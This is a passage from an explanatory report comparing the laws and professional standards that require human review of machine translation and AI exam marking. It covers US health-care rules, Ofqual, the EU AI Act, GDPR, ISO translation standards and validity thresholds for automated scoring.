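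Even if a hospital's software falls outside the definition, the hospital must still offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpreting. A qualified interpreter has demonstrated proficiency in both spoken languages and follows interpreters' ethical principles. The machine translation clause specifies a human translator, but the definition of a qualified interpreter doesn't specify a human, so a software company might argue that its product qualifies. That argument looks weak, because it is hard to see how a program could follow a profession's ethics, but the wording doesn't expressly exclude software.

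Reviewing speech is also difficult in practice. A patient may act on the software's translation before a translator can check it, and the translator can't check it afterward without a recording or transcript.

A California bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI without human review from the definitions of a qualified interpreter and a qualified translator. It was pending in the state Senate in May 2026, according to Nguyen. California's AB 3030 already requires a disclaimer on AI-generated patient communications that no human has reviewed. A provider can avoid the disclaimer by having a licensed health professional review the message, but that professional may not be able to read the patient's language. Texas requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI.

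**Enforcement.** HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints. It gives substantial weight to how important the communication was to the patient and also considers the hospital's written procedures. It can consider circumstances too, such as how hard it is for a small rural clinic to find an interpreter at midnight. The rules set no fixed fine for an unreviewed translation. The heaviest sanction is the loss of federal funding, and in some cases patients can sue.

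HHS seems not to have penalised a hospital under the machine translation clause in any published case, though it still enforces other duties to communicate. In September 2026 the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its care of a deaf patient in the emergency department. The lack of cases on machine translation doesn't mean that hospitals comply. *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a US Commission on Civil Rights report that lists overreliance on machine translation or AI without clear quality controls among the obstacles patients face.

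The legal background has also become less favourable to patients. In 2025 the Justice Department issued new guidance on language access. NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), a commentary by an immigrants' rights organisation, argues that the underlying civil rights law still applies. HHS then issued a final rule under Title VI, the 1964 civil rights law that also covers recipients of federal money. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the rule ends the use of disparate impact, under which a policy counts as discriminatory if it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to.

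An English-only discharge letter is a typical example of disparate impact. The machine translation clause, by contrast, is a specific duty in separate regulations, and a hospital can break it without anyone proving a wider pattern of harm. The clause as worded should therefore still apply after the change, but it is unclear whether officials who no longer look for unintended discrimination will spend much time enforcing it.

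### Exams in England

Exam boards must follow Ofqual's General Conditions for the qualifications it regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels. The conditions define an assessor as a person who marks or reviews marking, and require boards to use criteria that assessors understand and apply accurately and consistently. Software can't be an assessor under this definition, so a board that let software alone determine a mark would break the rules. Ofqual can fine a board up to 10% of its turnover or stop it from offering regulated qualifications.

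The working paper of January 2026 gives two reasons for keeping the rule: marking decisions require human judgement, and AI carries risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. Williamson distinguishes reckoning, which resembles calculation, from judgement, which involves deliberation, and she argues that language models only reckon. As evidence of inaccuracy, she cites research in which engines based on the language model BERT gave undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words and to on-topic nonsense written in complex language. A generative model can also return a punctuation mark instead of a score.

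The judgement argument would still apply if the errors disappeared, but Williamson doesn't treat it as final in the working paper. She accepts that there are principled arguments for using AI marks in important exams, given the right conditions and safeguards. She objects that the evidence doesn't yet support this in general, and that doing well on one exam doesn't show that AI will do well on another. Some researchers she cites want developers to test the software on each exam's new questions. People would have to mark some of the answers first, which would reduce the savings.

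The paper leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Williamson calls this a key question for regulation and doesn't answer it.

The wording of the current rule is also unclear. In most places the paper describes the rule as forbidding AI as the "sole" means of determining a mark, but in one it refers to AI as "sole or primary marker". The difference matters for a board that lets software mark every script and has examiners re-mark one in ten. If only sole marking is forbidden, the board might claim that people take part in the process, though it would still seem to be breaking the rule because nine students in ten get only the software's mark.

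Williamson describes marking as a values-based activity that draws on examiners' subject knowledge and on educational and cultural values. These values change over time, but a model trained on past marks preserves those of the year its training data came from. If examiners gradually came to accept proverbs as support for an argument, a model trained on marks from 2026 would still reject them in 2030. Williamson also asks how students' writing might change if they knew that no person would read it.

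Ofqual maintained its position later in 2026, when Bauckham defended human marking to MPs as a matter of natural justice. The rule remains in force, but it doesn't cover practice papers, universities' own exams, or tests that schools set themselves.

### State tests in the United States

No federal rule requires a person to mark American school tests. States must show that their tests are valid and reliable, but they can choose who or what does the marking.

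Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests in December 2023. The Texas Education Agency planned for people to score about a quarter of the answers, so the engine alone would normally score the rest. Florida also lets software score most of the essays in its state writing test. Either arrangement would break Ofqual's rule in England.

In Texas, the engine passes an answer to a person when its confidence in the score is low or when it doesn't recognise the type of answer, for example because it contains a lot of slang or words from another language. This gives some culturally marked writing a human reader, which Ofqual's rule doesn't specifically provide for. But it works only if the engine detects that the answer is unusual. "My grandmother be singing when she cook" contains no slang or foreign words, so the engine could give it a wrong score with high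 confidence. The faulty scores in Massachusetts were discovered only because a teacher happened to see both the essays and the marks.

The Texas system may not last in its present form, because the state is due to replace its current tests from the 2027–28 school year.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including evaluating learning outcomes at any level of education. The list therefore covers software that marks school essays or university exams.

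Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention.

Article 26 requires deployers, such as exam boards, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to the conditions for a real final judgement. It doesn't mention knowledge of the student's culture or time, although "support" might include time. It also doesn't protect an examiner who disagrees with the software from being sent for retraining.

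Neither article requires a person to approve every mark. A board might comply by having a small trained team monitor the software, though the team can miss an unfair mark for one student. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a high-risk decision that significantly affects them, so the student could ask for one afterwards.

Under Article 6, a system that falls within Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a preparatory task or checks work that a person has already completed. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists the "translation of initial documents" as a preparatory task. Its example of checking completed work is software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern, which resembles the quality checks that Ofqual supports.

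The translation example matters most for asylum. Annex III also lists systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, so a translation tool built for that purpose might otherwise count as high-risk. The recital suggests that it usually doesn't. But a mistake like "brother" for *bhai* can decide a case, and the translation is then more than a preparatory step. A lawyer could argue that an interview record isn't an "initial document", and that the exemption excludes anything that materially influences the decision. Courts haven't ruled on this argument yet, but it has a fair chance because recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create rules of their own.

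Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list the translation of hospital letters or consent forms. The EU therefore treats most translation as low-risk, although it treats marking as high-risk. The United States has a specific federal rule for translation in hospitals but none for marking.

Companies that breach the duties on high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties for marking were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027. Until then, a European exam board using AI is mainly subject to data protection law and its own country's exam rules.

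### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

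Exam marking falls within the GDPR because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. A mark in a university entrance exam would probably have a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, but one mark in a weekly test probably wouldn't.

Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off the result as a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. An examiner who confirms 200 marks a day without time to read the essays would struggle to meet this standard.

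In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave the person without effective protection, since the agency would deny making a decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

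The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that supplies marks to a school. If teachers confirm nearly every mark, the contractor's software is arguably making the decision, and the contractor can't avoid Article 22 by saying that the teachers make the final decision. The argument is much weaker if teachers often change the marks after reading the answers. The court was considering credit scores, so this extension to marking is plausible but untested.

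Article 22 of the GDPR is less useful against a bad translation, because a translation isn't a decision about anyone. Other parts of the GDPR may help, since they require personal data to be accurate and let people have errors corrected. If an asylum applicant finds out that her file wrongly records a brother, she could ask the office to correct it.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The statute therefore addresses nominal review, but it doesn't define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and allows ministers to specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

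The Act is also more permissive than the EU's rule. It generally allows significant automated decisions as long as people are told about them and can make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. British data law alone might therefore let an exam board use software as the sole marker if candidates had a right of appeal, but Ofqual's rule forbids it.

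Fines for breaking these rules can reach €20 million in the EU and £17.5 million in the UK, or in either case 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

### Courts, asylum offices and certified translations

Most rules on translation for courts and immigration offices don't mention machines. They require a person to vouch for the result.

In US federal courts, an interpreter must be qualified and must swear or affirm that they will translate truly. Anyone who submits a foreign-language document to the US immigration authorities must attach a full English translation, and the translator must certify that it is accurate and that they are competent to translate. The authorities can reject a document without this certificate, and knowingly making a false one can be a crime.

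These rules don't prohibit machine translation, so a competent translator could correct a machine's draft against the original and honestly sign the certificate. But the official can't easily tell that certificate from one signed by someone who can't read the original.

Britain's Immigration Rules require a translation submitted with an application to carry the name and signature of the translator or of "an authorised official of the translation company". The official may never have read the document and may not know the language. For some applications, the rules also require certification by a qualified translator.

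A 2010 EU directive entitles suspects in criminal cases to interpreting and to written translations of essential documents, both good enough to keep the proceedings fair. Suspects can complain if the quality is too low. The standard concerns the quality of the translation rather than how it was produced, so a good machine translation might meet it.

EU asylum law is the clearest about culture. The directive that governed procedures until June 2026 required interviewers to be competent to take account of the applicant's cultural origin, and interpreters to be able to ensure appropriate communication. The regulation that replaced it keeps these requirements and allows a cultural mediator to attend. Applicants can also comment on translation errors in the record before the authority decides. If someone reads the record back to her in Hindi, the applicant who said *bhai* can explain that she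 meant her cousin. A correction at this stage helps her far more than one made on appeal, after an official has decided she was lying.

In the United States, an applicant who can't proceed in English at an asylum office interview generally has to bring a competent adult interpreter at their own expense. The interpreter must be fluent in both languages but isn't required to know the applicant's culture.

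The table compares the main rules as they stood in October 2026.

| Rule | When it applies | What a person must do | Consequence of a breach | Status | Does it mention culture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health care, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) | Text is critical, accuracy is essential, or the source is complex, non-literal or technical | A qualified translator reviews the output | Investigation, possible loss of federal funds, sometimes a lawsuit | In the code on 20 July 2026 | Not in the clause, but in HHS's explanation |
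| Ofqual's General Conditions | Regulated qualifications in England | Assess the work, though how much involvement is enough remains open | Fine of up to 10% of turnover, or loss of recognition | In force | Not in the marking rule, but in the working paper |
| Texas scoring policy | Written answers in state tests | Score about a quarter of them | No set penalty for a wrong score | In use, with new tests due from 2027–28 | No, but slang and other languages can trigger human scoring |
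| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI that evaluates learning outcomes | Oversee the system, with competence and authority | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | Only in a recital, which mentions cultural diversity |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Intervene if the affected person asks | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | In force | No |
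| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the affected person asks | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | In force | No |
| US immigration documents | Any document in a foreign language | The translator certifies accuracy and competence | The office can reject the document | In force | No |
| EU asylum procedure | Personal interviews | Interpret, and take account of the applicant's background | The applicant can correct the record or appeal | New regulation applies since June 2026 | Yes, including cultural origin |

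## What professional standards ask for

A US hospital must have a qualified translator review the letter about the blood thinner, but the regulations don't describe what that review involves. Professional standards are much more detailed, but nearly all of them are voluntary, so a hospital or exam board has to follow one only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

### ISO 17100 and the second person

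The best-known translation standard is ISO 17100, *Translation services* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization. It applies to translation companies, freelancers and in-house departments. A provider can have a certification body audit its compliance and then advertise the certificate.

Clause 3 covers people and requires translators to have six competences: translation, command of both languages, research, knowledge of both cultures, technical skills and knowledge of the subject. Cultural competence is the ability to use information on "behavioural standards, up-to-date terminology, value systems, and locale". Meera's knowledge that a *bhai* can be a cousin would count as cultural competence.

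The provider must record how it established these competences. It must also hold proof that the translator has a translation degree, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time translating, or five years of full-time translating. A 2017 amendment also addressed qualifications. The man who learned Hindi from a textbook could easily have a degree and two years' experience, and neither would show that he knows how Hindi speakers refer to their cousins.

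Under Clause 5, the translator checks the translation, and then a second person revises it. ISO defines revision as comparing the translation with the source, and review as reading only the translation. Revision is compulsory, but review takes place only if the client has ordered it. Revisers must meet the same requirements as translators and also have experience in the subject, whereas reviewers only have to be experts in the subject.

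A Polish gynaecologist could therefore "review" Ewa's consent form without seeing the English. This kind of review can still be useful, since the gynaecologist might ask why a patient wouldn't be allowed to have children after the operation. But the US rule doesn't use ISO's definitions, and a hospital that buys a "reviewed" translation should ask which check it is getting.

ISO 17100 secures two of the five conditions for a real final judgement: knowledge and access to the source. It sets no minimum time per page and doesn't deal with translators' pay. Its treatment of authority is mixed. *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* (Barros, 2017) describes revision as "recommending or implementing corrections". A reviser who may only recommend corrections is in the same position as Meera when her manager makes the final decision.

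The project manager then confirms that the translation meets the client's specifications and releases it. Project managers must understand how translation works, but they don't have to know either language. They may therefore be unable to read the text they release, and must then trust that the reviser's corrections were made.

The standard is clearer about responsibility. A provider that subcontracts work keeps "full responsibility" for ensuring that the subcontractor meets the requirements, so an agency couldn't excuse itself to an auditor by blaming a freelancer. But this responsibility is for following the standard, and it doesn't settle who would compensate Ewa.

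### Where the machine comes in

ISO 17100 excludes machine translation followed by post-editing. But under a note to its definition of post-editing, a translator who uses a machine's suggestion inside an editing tool isn't post-editing. Suppose two translators each produce a leaflet of 200 sentences. One opens the English text in an editing tool and accepts the software's suggestion for 180 sentences. The other receives a file that the software has already translated and leaves the same 180 sentences unchanged. Only the first leaflet can count as human translation under ISO 17100, although the two may be identical.

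ISO last confirmed the standard in 2020 and now lists it as "to be revised" (ISO, 2015). A working group has prepared a draft of the new edition, according to ISO's project page. In *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, Balbo describes what the group is likely to argue about. She writes for the Association of Translation Companies (ATC), whose members would have to pay for stricter rules and whose certification arm sells audits.

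One dispute is whether post-editing counts as revision or as translation. If it counts as revision, the machine is treated as the translator and the post-editor as the reviser, so only one human reads the translation. If it counts as translation, another human has to revise the post-edited text and may catch what the post-editor missed.

Balbo reports that critics also call the qualification rules Eurocentric because they don't suit languages with few resources. Few universities teach translation from Somali, and a Somali speaker may find it hard to get five years of full-time work. A looser rule would let in people who know the culture but have never trained as translators. AI discharge instructions were also worst in Somali, so Somali-speaking patients most need competent checkers.

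### ISO 18587 and full post-editing

Post-editing has its own standard, ISO 18587, which ISO (2017) justifies by claiming that no machine's output equals human translation. That claim has been harder to defend since the WMT25 competition. The error rates in machine-translated discharge instructions are now a stronger argument for post-editing medical texts.

The standard requires post-editors to have much the same competences as translators, including cultural competence. Its requirements cover only full post-editing. It describes light post-editing only in an annex that sets no requirements, so a hospital that orders a light edit from a certified company gets a service that the requirements don't cover.

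Light post-editing aims at a "merely comprehensible text", and the faulty Polish letter was perfectly comprehensible. Under the standard, post-editing in general includes checking accuracy, so an editor who left the error in would have failed to meet it, but the definition of light post-editing is a poor guide for someone in a hurry.

Many companies also use guidelines from TAUS, an industry group, which tells editors to keep as much of the machine's output as possible. This saves time and avoids pointless rewording, but it also gives a hurried editor a reason to leave "brother" unchanged. TAUS does ask editors to remove "culturally unacceptable" content, but that rule concerns offence, so it doesn't cover translating *niangjia* as "her family", which is inoffensive.

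ISO 18587 is further along in its revision than ISO 17100. In the article *ISO 18587*, also written for the ATC, Crossley expected the new edition in October 2026. According to DIN (2026), the German standards body, the draft is open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, so that date has slipped. Crossley also reported that the group had wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" but couldn't change the title of an existing standard. The draft's title, however, does use "non-human translation".

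The draft includes several things that the 2017 edition lacks. DIN's contents list has clauses on responsibility for subcontracted work, revision, and whether a text is suitable for machine translation. One annex gives questions for deciding suitability, and another covers quality estimation.

The suitability check could help most with cultural meaning, because it comes before anyone has seen a fluent translation. A project manager who had to ask whether an asylum interview contained kinship terms might send the interview straight to Meera. The annex on quality estimation could do harm if companies took it as permission to skip segments with good scores, since quality estimators are poor at finding cultural errors.

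### Labels and error categories

ISO certificates describe the provider, so a patient can't learn from them how a particular letter was translated. ASTM International, an American standards body, provides labels for the translation itself in F2575-23, its practice for translation. These labels distinguish a "bilingually reviewed translation" from an "unedited machine translation".

The first label describes the check, not who or what wrote the draft, so a properly post-edited text can carry it. This is sensible, since Ewa needed a form that somebody had compared with the English, no matter who had typed the Polish. If her form had carried the second label, in Polish, she would at least have known to ask, but she still wouldn't have known which sentence to doubt. A "bilingually reviewed" label also looks the same after a thirty-second review as after a thorough one.

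Somebody has to evaluate the translations to find out how good the checking was, and ISO 5060 (2024) explains how. It sorts errors into seven categories, according to the Chartered Institute of Linguists' *ISO Resources*, and rates each one as critical, major or minor. Translating *bhai* as "brother" would be an accuracy error. The jasmine that reminds Indonesian readers of funerals would fit under "audience appropriateness", a category that automatic measures such as BLEU don't have. Evaluators need cultural knowledge as well as both languages. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) notes that the method works for both human and machine translation and that it assumes people do the evaluating.

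CulT-Eval ranks errors by how much meaning survives, a weakness that severity ratings would help with. An evaluator using ISO 5060 could rate the error "she went back to her family" as critical in a witness statement and minor in a novel.

### What translators' and interpreters' bodies say

Associations set rules for their own members. The code of ethics of the American Translators Association (ATA) begins with the duty to convey meaning "between people and cultures faithfully, accurately, and impartially". Members must work within their capabilities, so a translator must turn down an asylum interview in a dialect she doesn't know. They must also agree all terms with the client in advance. The ATA can discipline members who break the code, but it has no power over the company that employs them or over translators who never joined.

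The Translator's Charter of the International Federation of Translators (FIT) makes every translation the "sole responsibility of the translator", whatever the contract says, and requires translators to refuse to give a text an interpretation they don't approve of. FIT adopted the charter in 1963 and last amended it in 1994, when a translator normally decided every word.

In post-editing, one half of the charter can apply without the other. The post-editor who has to edit 714 words an hour would bear sole responsibility for Ewa's form, which makes the post-editor a clear example of a moral crumple zone. She could refuse the job only if she could afford to. ISO 17100 makes the provider responsible for subcontracted work, which seems fairer when the provider chose the software and the deadline.

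Under the ATA's code, members ask for compensation "commensurate with our abilities", and under FIT's charter they strive for fair pay. Neither document gives a figure, and competition law makes it risky for an association to recommend rates. These clauses would have done little to help the translator whose company cut her rate by 30%.

Moorkens thinks a company should ideally consult everyone involved before it moves to post-editing. He also describes a translator who objects to machine translation on principle. Her work arrives through an automated system with no brief and no human contact, and a later owner of the company uses her translations to train the kind of software she opposes. A right to refuse would be little use to her unless someone told her what she was agreeing to. The missing brief would also be a problem under ISO 17100, which requires translators to follow the project's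 purpose and specifications.

The Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a British body, likewise expects members to accept only work they are competent to do. It also examines translators for a diploma, which ATC's certification arm accepts as evidence of the competences and qualifications in ISO 17100.

Interpreters have less time than translators to correct a mistake, and their professional bodies have concentrated on the listener's rights. The SAFE-AI Task Force, an American group of interpreters, companies and users of interpreting, published guidance in 2024 with four principles: the user's autonomy, safety and wellbeing, openness about quality, and accountability for errors and harm. In a hospital, autonomy means that a patient should know when software is interpreting and be able to ask for a person. The guidance is advisory, and nobody audits hospitals for compliance.

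ISO has so far kept software out of its general interpreting standard. Slator's *ISO 18841 Interpreting Standard* reports that the draft revision of ISO 18841 states that "AI-driven interpreting is outside the scope of this document". Companies therefore cannot advertise their software as certified under the standard, and hospitals that use such software get no guidance from the standard.

### Evidence about scores

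Three American associations, for education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME), jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014. The *Standards* say that test developers should provide evidence that people can safely interpret and use the scores as intended, but do not certify examiners.

*Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) summarises the five kinds of evidence. For an essay test, developers would show that the tasks suit the ability they want to measure and that candidates use that ability when they write. They would also check that the questions work alike for different groups, compare the marks with something outside the test, such as later university grades, and study how the scores affect candidates.

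The evidence has to form a chain. In the measurement theorist Michael Kane's version, one has to show that the scoring is appropriate and unbiased, that a candidate would get about the same result on another occasion, and that the result indicates something about performance outside the test. If the scoring fails, good evidence for the later steps can't make up for it. For example, if a grading system deducted a point whenever a student used a proverb, its marks would be wrong even if they were perfectly consistent from one week to the next.

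For automated scoring, the *Standards* also ask developers to document why the algorithm is suitable and how accurate it is, and to collect evidence for relevant groups of candidates. Cultural meaning falls under this last requirement because the *Standards* treat it as a matter of fairness between groups. A developer therefore has to think of a group before anyone checks whether differences in cultural meaning affect its scores.

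The International Test Commission (ITC) and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP), a trade body, issued joint advisory guidelines on technology-based assessment in 2022. They cover scoring, privacy, security and fairness. ETS has published best practices for scoring written and spoken answers that cover both human and automated marking. Covering both is useful because a board that tests only its software can't tell whether it marks better than the examiners.

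### The Williamson thresholds

None of these documents specifies how much agreement is enough. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, all then at ETS, proposed figures in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), and much of the field has used them since. The last column below gives results for an invented exam with 10,000 essays, whose marks have a standard deviation of 1.

| Check | Limit | Invented exam |
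|---|---|---|
| Agreement between machine and examiner (QWK or correlation) | At least 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Drop from the agreement between two examiners | No more than 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Standardized mean difference, all candidates | No more than 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Standardized mean difference, any group | No more than 0.10 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.70 means the machine's marks account for about half of the variation in the examiners' marks. Below that, most of the variation is unexplained. The second check fails a machine if its marks agree with the examiners' marks far less than the examiners' marks agree with each other.

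GPT-4o's marking in the 2024 ETS draft was too harsh to meet these limits. Its average mark was 0.9 below the examiners'. For that gap to be within 0.15 of a standard deviation, the marks would need a standard deviation of at least six, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 6.

The invented exam passes every check. But suppose the group in the last row is 1,000 Black students, 60 of whom wrote in African American Language. If the machine took one mark off each of those 60 essays and was right on average about the rest, the group's average would fall by 60 ÷ 1,000, or 0.06 of a mark, which is within the limit. If the board treated the dialect essays as a separate group, the difference would be 1.00, ten times the limit.

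The framework covers more than these four numbers. Burstein and LaFlair describe its other parts, which include checking that the machine measures what the mark scheme describes, comparing its marks with independent measures, testing it on other tasks, and telling the people who use the scores about its strengths and limits. The numbers are easier to report than the rest, but a company that quotes only its kappa has done a small part of what the framework covers.

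Attempts to trick the software provide another kind of evidence. Burstein and LaFlair describe a 2002 study in which Powers and colleagues invited people to write essays that e-rater would mark too high or too low. Long, repetitive essays affected its scores. A board could run a similar challenge to look for cultural bias, by asking teachers to submit good essays that they expect the software to undermark.

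### When a language model marks

The thresholds date from a time when designers chose the features that earned marks. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca and colleagues (2024) compare the evidence needed for human examiners, feature-based engines and generative models. They ask for the most evidence for generative models, because nobody can see how these models reach a mark and because they may give the same answer different marks.

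Consistency needs its own test because a good average can hide inconsistent marking. If an essay deserves a 4 and a model gives it 3 on half its runs and 5 on the other half, the average is right, but a student whose essay is marked once gets the wrong mark. A board can measure this by having the model mark each script in a sample several times. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, since the old results apply only to the previous version.

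Casabianca and colleagues also consider combining the marks of several AI systems when there are no human marks, which might cover more of the construct than one system would. But if all the systems learned from text in which proverbs rarely count as evidence, adding another won't help the Nigerian student whose essay relies on a saying about an elder and a tree.

They leave open how much human involvement is the minimum, as does Ofqual's working paper. So neither the researchers who specialise in evidence about scores nor the regulator that insists on human judgement has an answer to the question an exam board most needs to settle. Evidence alone can't settle it, because the minimum depends partly on what we owe the student.

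### Test makers and writing teachers

Burstein and LaFlair work for Duolingo, which sells an English test that relies heavily on AI. In 2023 the company published responsible-AI standards for the test under four headings: validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. The ATP has issued similar guidance for its members. Both draw on respectable sources, such as the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, but the companies write these rules, decide whether they have met them, and profit if universities trust the result.

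Burstein and LaFlair call human oversight "essential" in high-stakes tests. They say people should review questions written by AI, and human proctors should verify suspected cheating flagged by AI. For marks, they ask for evaluations showing that the scores are accurate. A person would therefore decide whether a candidate had cheated, but might not review a low mark. That could be reasonable if the scores are accurate. It is also cheaper than having people review every mark, because few candidates are accused of cheating.

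Writing teachers have mostly opposed machine scoring outright. The Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an American association of writing teachers, declared its opposition in 2004. In 2013 its parent body, the National Council of Teachers of English, published *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, which argues that computers can't recognise logic, clarity or an effective appeal to readers, and that they reward surface features such as long words. Language models can now discuss an essay's logic, which weakens the first claim, but their marks may not depend on it.

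Another of the council's arguments has held up better. The council says that machines match examiners partly because testing companies train the examiners to mark like machines, quickly and by a narrow scheme. If so, a high kappa shows that both fail to assess the same things. Teachers also have an interest in who does the marking, because it is paid work for some of them and a source of authority for most.

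The CCCC also adopted a resolution in 1974, *Students' Right to Their Own Language*, which goes further than any of the testing standards in defending students' use of their own dialects. Under the resolution, a mark scheme could be challenged for including standard grammar as a criterion, whereas under the *Standards* the only question would be whether the test is meant to measure it.

### One proverb under both sets of standards

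Suppose Asha's history answer goes to a certified translation company instead of the school's software. A qualified translator puts her proverb into English as "The one who knows the secrets of the house brings down Lanka," and a reviser approves it. Both know what it means, but the exam board has told them not to add explanations in case this helps the candidate. Because they followed the specification, the company has met ISO 17100, even though the English examiner still doesn't understand how Lanka relates to the Gunpowder Plot.

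Under the earlier rule, translators may add what the original's readers already knew, so a note saying "proverb about betrayal from within" would have been fair. The translators were competent to write it, but their instructions prevented them. An auditor would probably find nothing wrong, because auditors check qualifications and procedures, and nobody has to measure how often examiners misunderstand the translations.

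Checks under the testing standards could miss the same problem for a different reason. Suppose the scoring software marks 5,000 answers and gives three marks too few to each of 40 answers translated from Hindi. If the examiners who supply the comparison marks also read only the English, they will give those answers the same low marks, and the comparison will show no difference between the software and the examiners.

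If Hindi-speaking history teachers marked the 40 originals, their marks would reveal a gap of 2.0 standard deviations (on marks with a standard deviation of 1.5), twenty times the limit for a group. The testing standards therefore contain a check that would expose the fault, provided that someone treats translated answers as a group and pays for people who can read the originals. The ITC also publishes guidelines on translating tests for other cultures, but these are mainly about translating the questions, and Asha's problem began with her answer.

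Translation and testing standards could each fill a gap in the other. Translation standards call for a person who knows both cultures to work on every text, but they call for little evidence that this person catches errors. Testing standards call for extensive evidence about scores, but an exam board can meet most of them without anyone having read a particular student's essay.

| Standard | Is it binding? | Who checks compliance? | Does it cover cultural meaning? | Who is responsible? |
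|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 17100 | Only through a contract or tender | Certification bodies | As a competence of translators and revisers | The provider, including for subcontracted work |
| ISO 18587 (2017) | Only through a contract or tender | Certification bodies | As a competence of post-editors | The provider |
| ASTM F2575-23 | Only through a contract or tender | Mostly the provider and its client | The labels don't show it | Whoever applies the label |
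| ATA code of ethics | On ATA members | The ATA, after a complaint | Yes, in its first duty | The individual translator |
| AERA, APA and NCME *Standards* | Indirectly, for US state tests | Federal reviewers of state tests, otherwise nobody | As fairness between groups | Test developers and users |
| Williamson, Xi and Breyer | No | The testing company | Only if it shows up as a group difference | The testing company |
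| Duolingo's responsible-AI standards | No | The company itself | Under fairness | The company |

US federal law requires state tests to be consistent with recognised professional standards, and reviewers examine the evidence that states submit. They assess each test as a whole, so their approval is weak evidence that any one student's mark is correct.

### Evidence on compliance

There is little published evidence on whether organisations follow these standards. Barros, a senior reviser at the United Nations, compared the UN's language services in New York with each requirement of ISO 17100. The UN wasn't certified, but its documents are important and it has the money to do the work properly. She interviewed staff from seven of the eight services and wrote to nine certified companies, three of which replied.

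The UN did well on the requirements for people. It had a documented competitive examination for staff translators, and only those who had shown the necessary skills and experience could become revisers. It did worse on project managers, who learned mostly on the job and whose competence it usually did not record.

Her account of how the UN tests staff translators is more worrying for cultural meaning. The examination covers translation, language and subject knowledge, and a two-year training period covers research and technical skills. These are all of the six competences in ISO 17100 except cultural competence. The examiners may well judge it as part of translation, since a candidate who missed an allusion would presumably lose marks. But if an employer this careful doesn't list it separately, a small agency probably doesn't either, and an auditor who finds a degree certificate in the file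 has little reason to ask about cultural competence.
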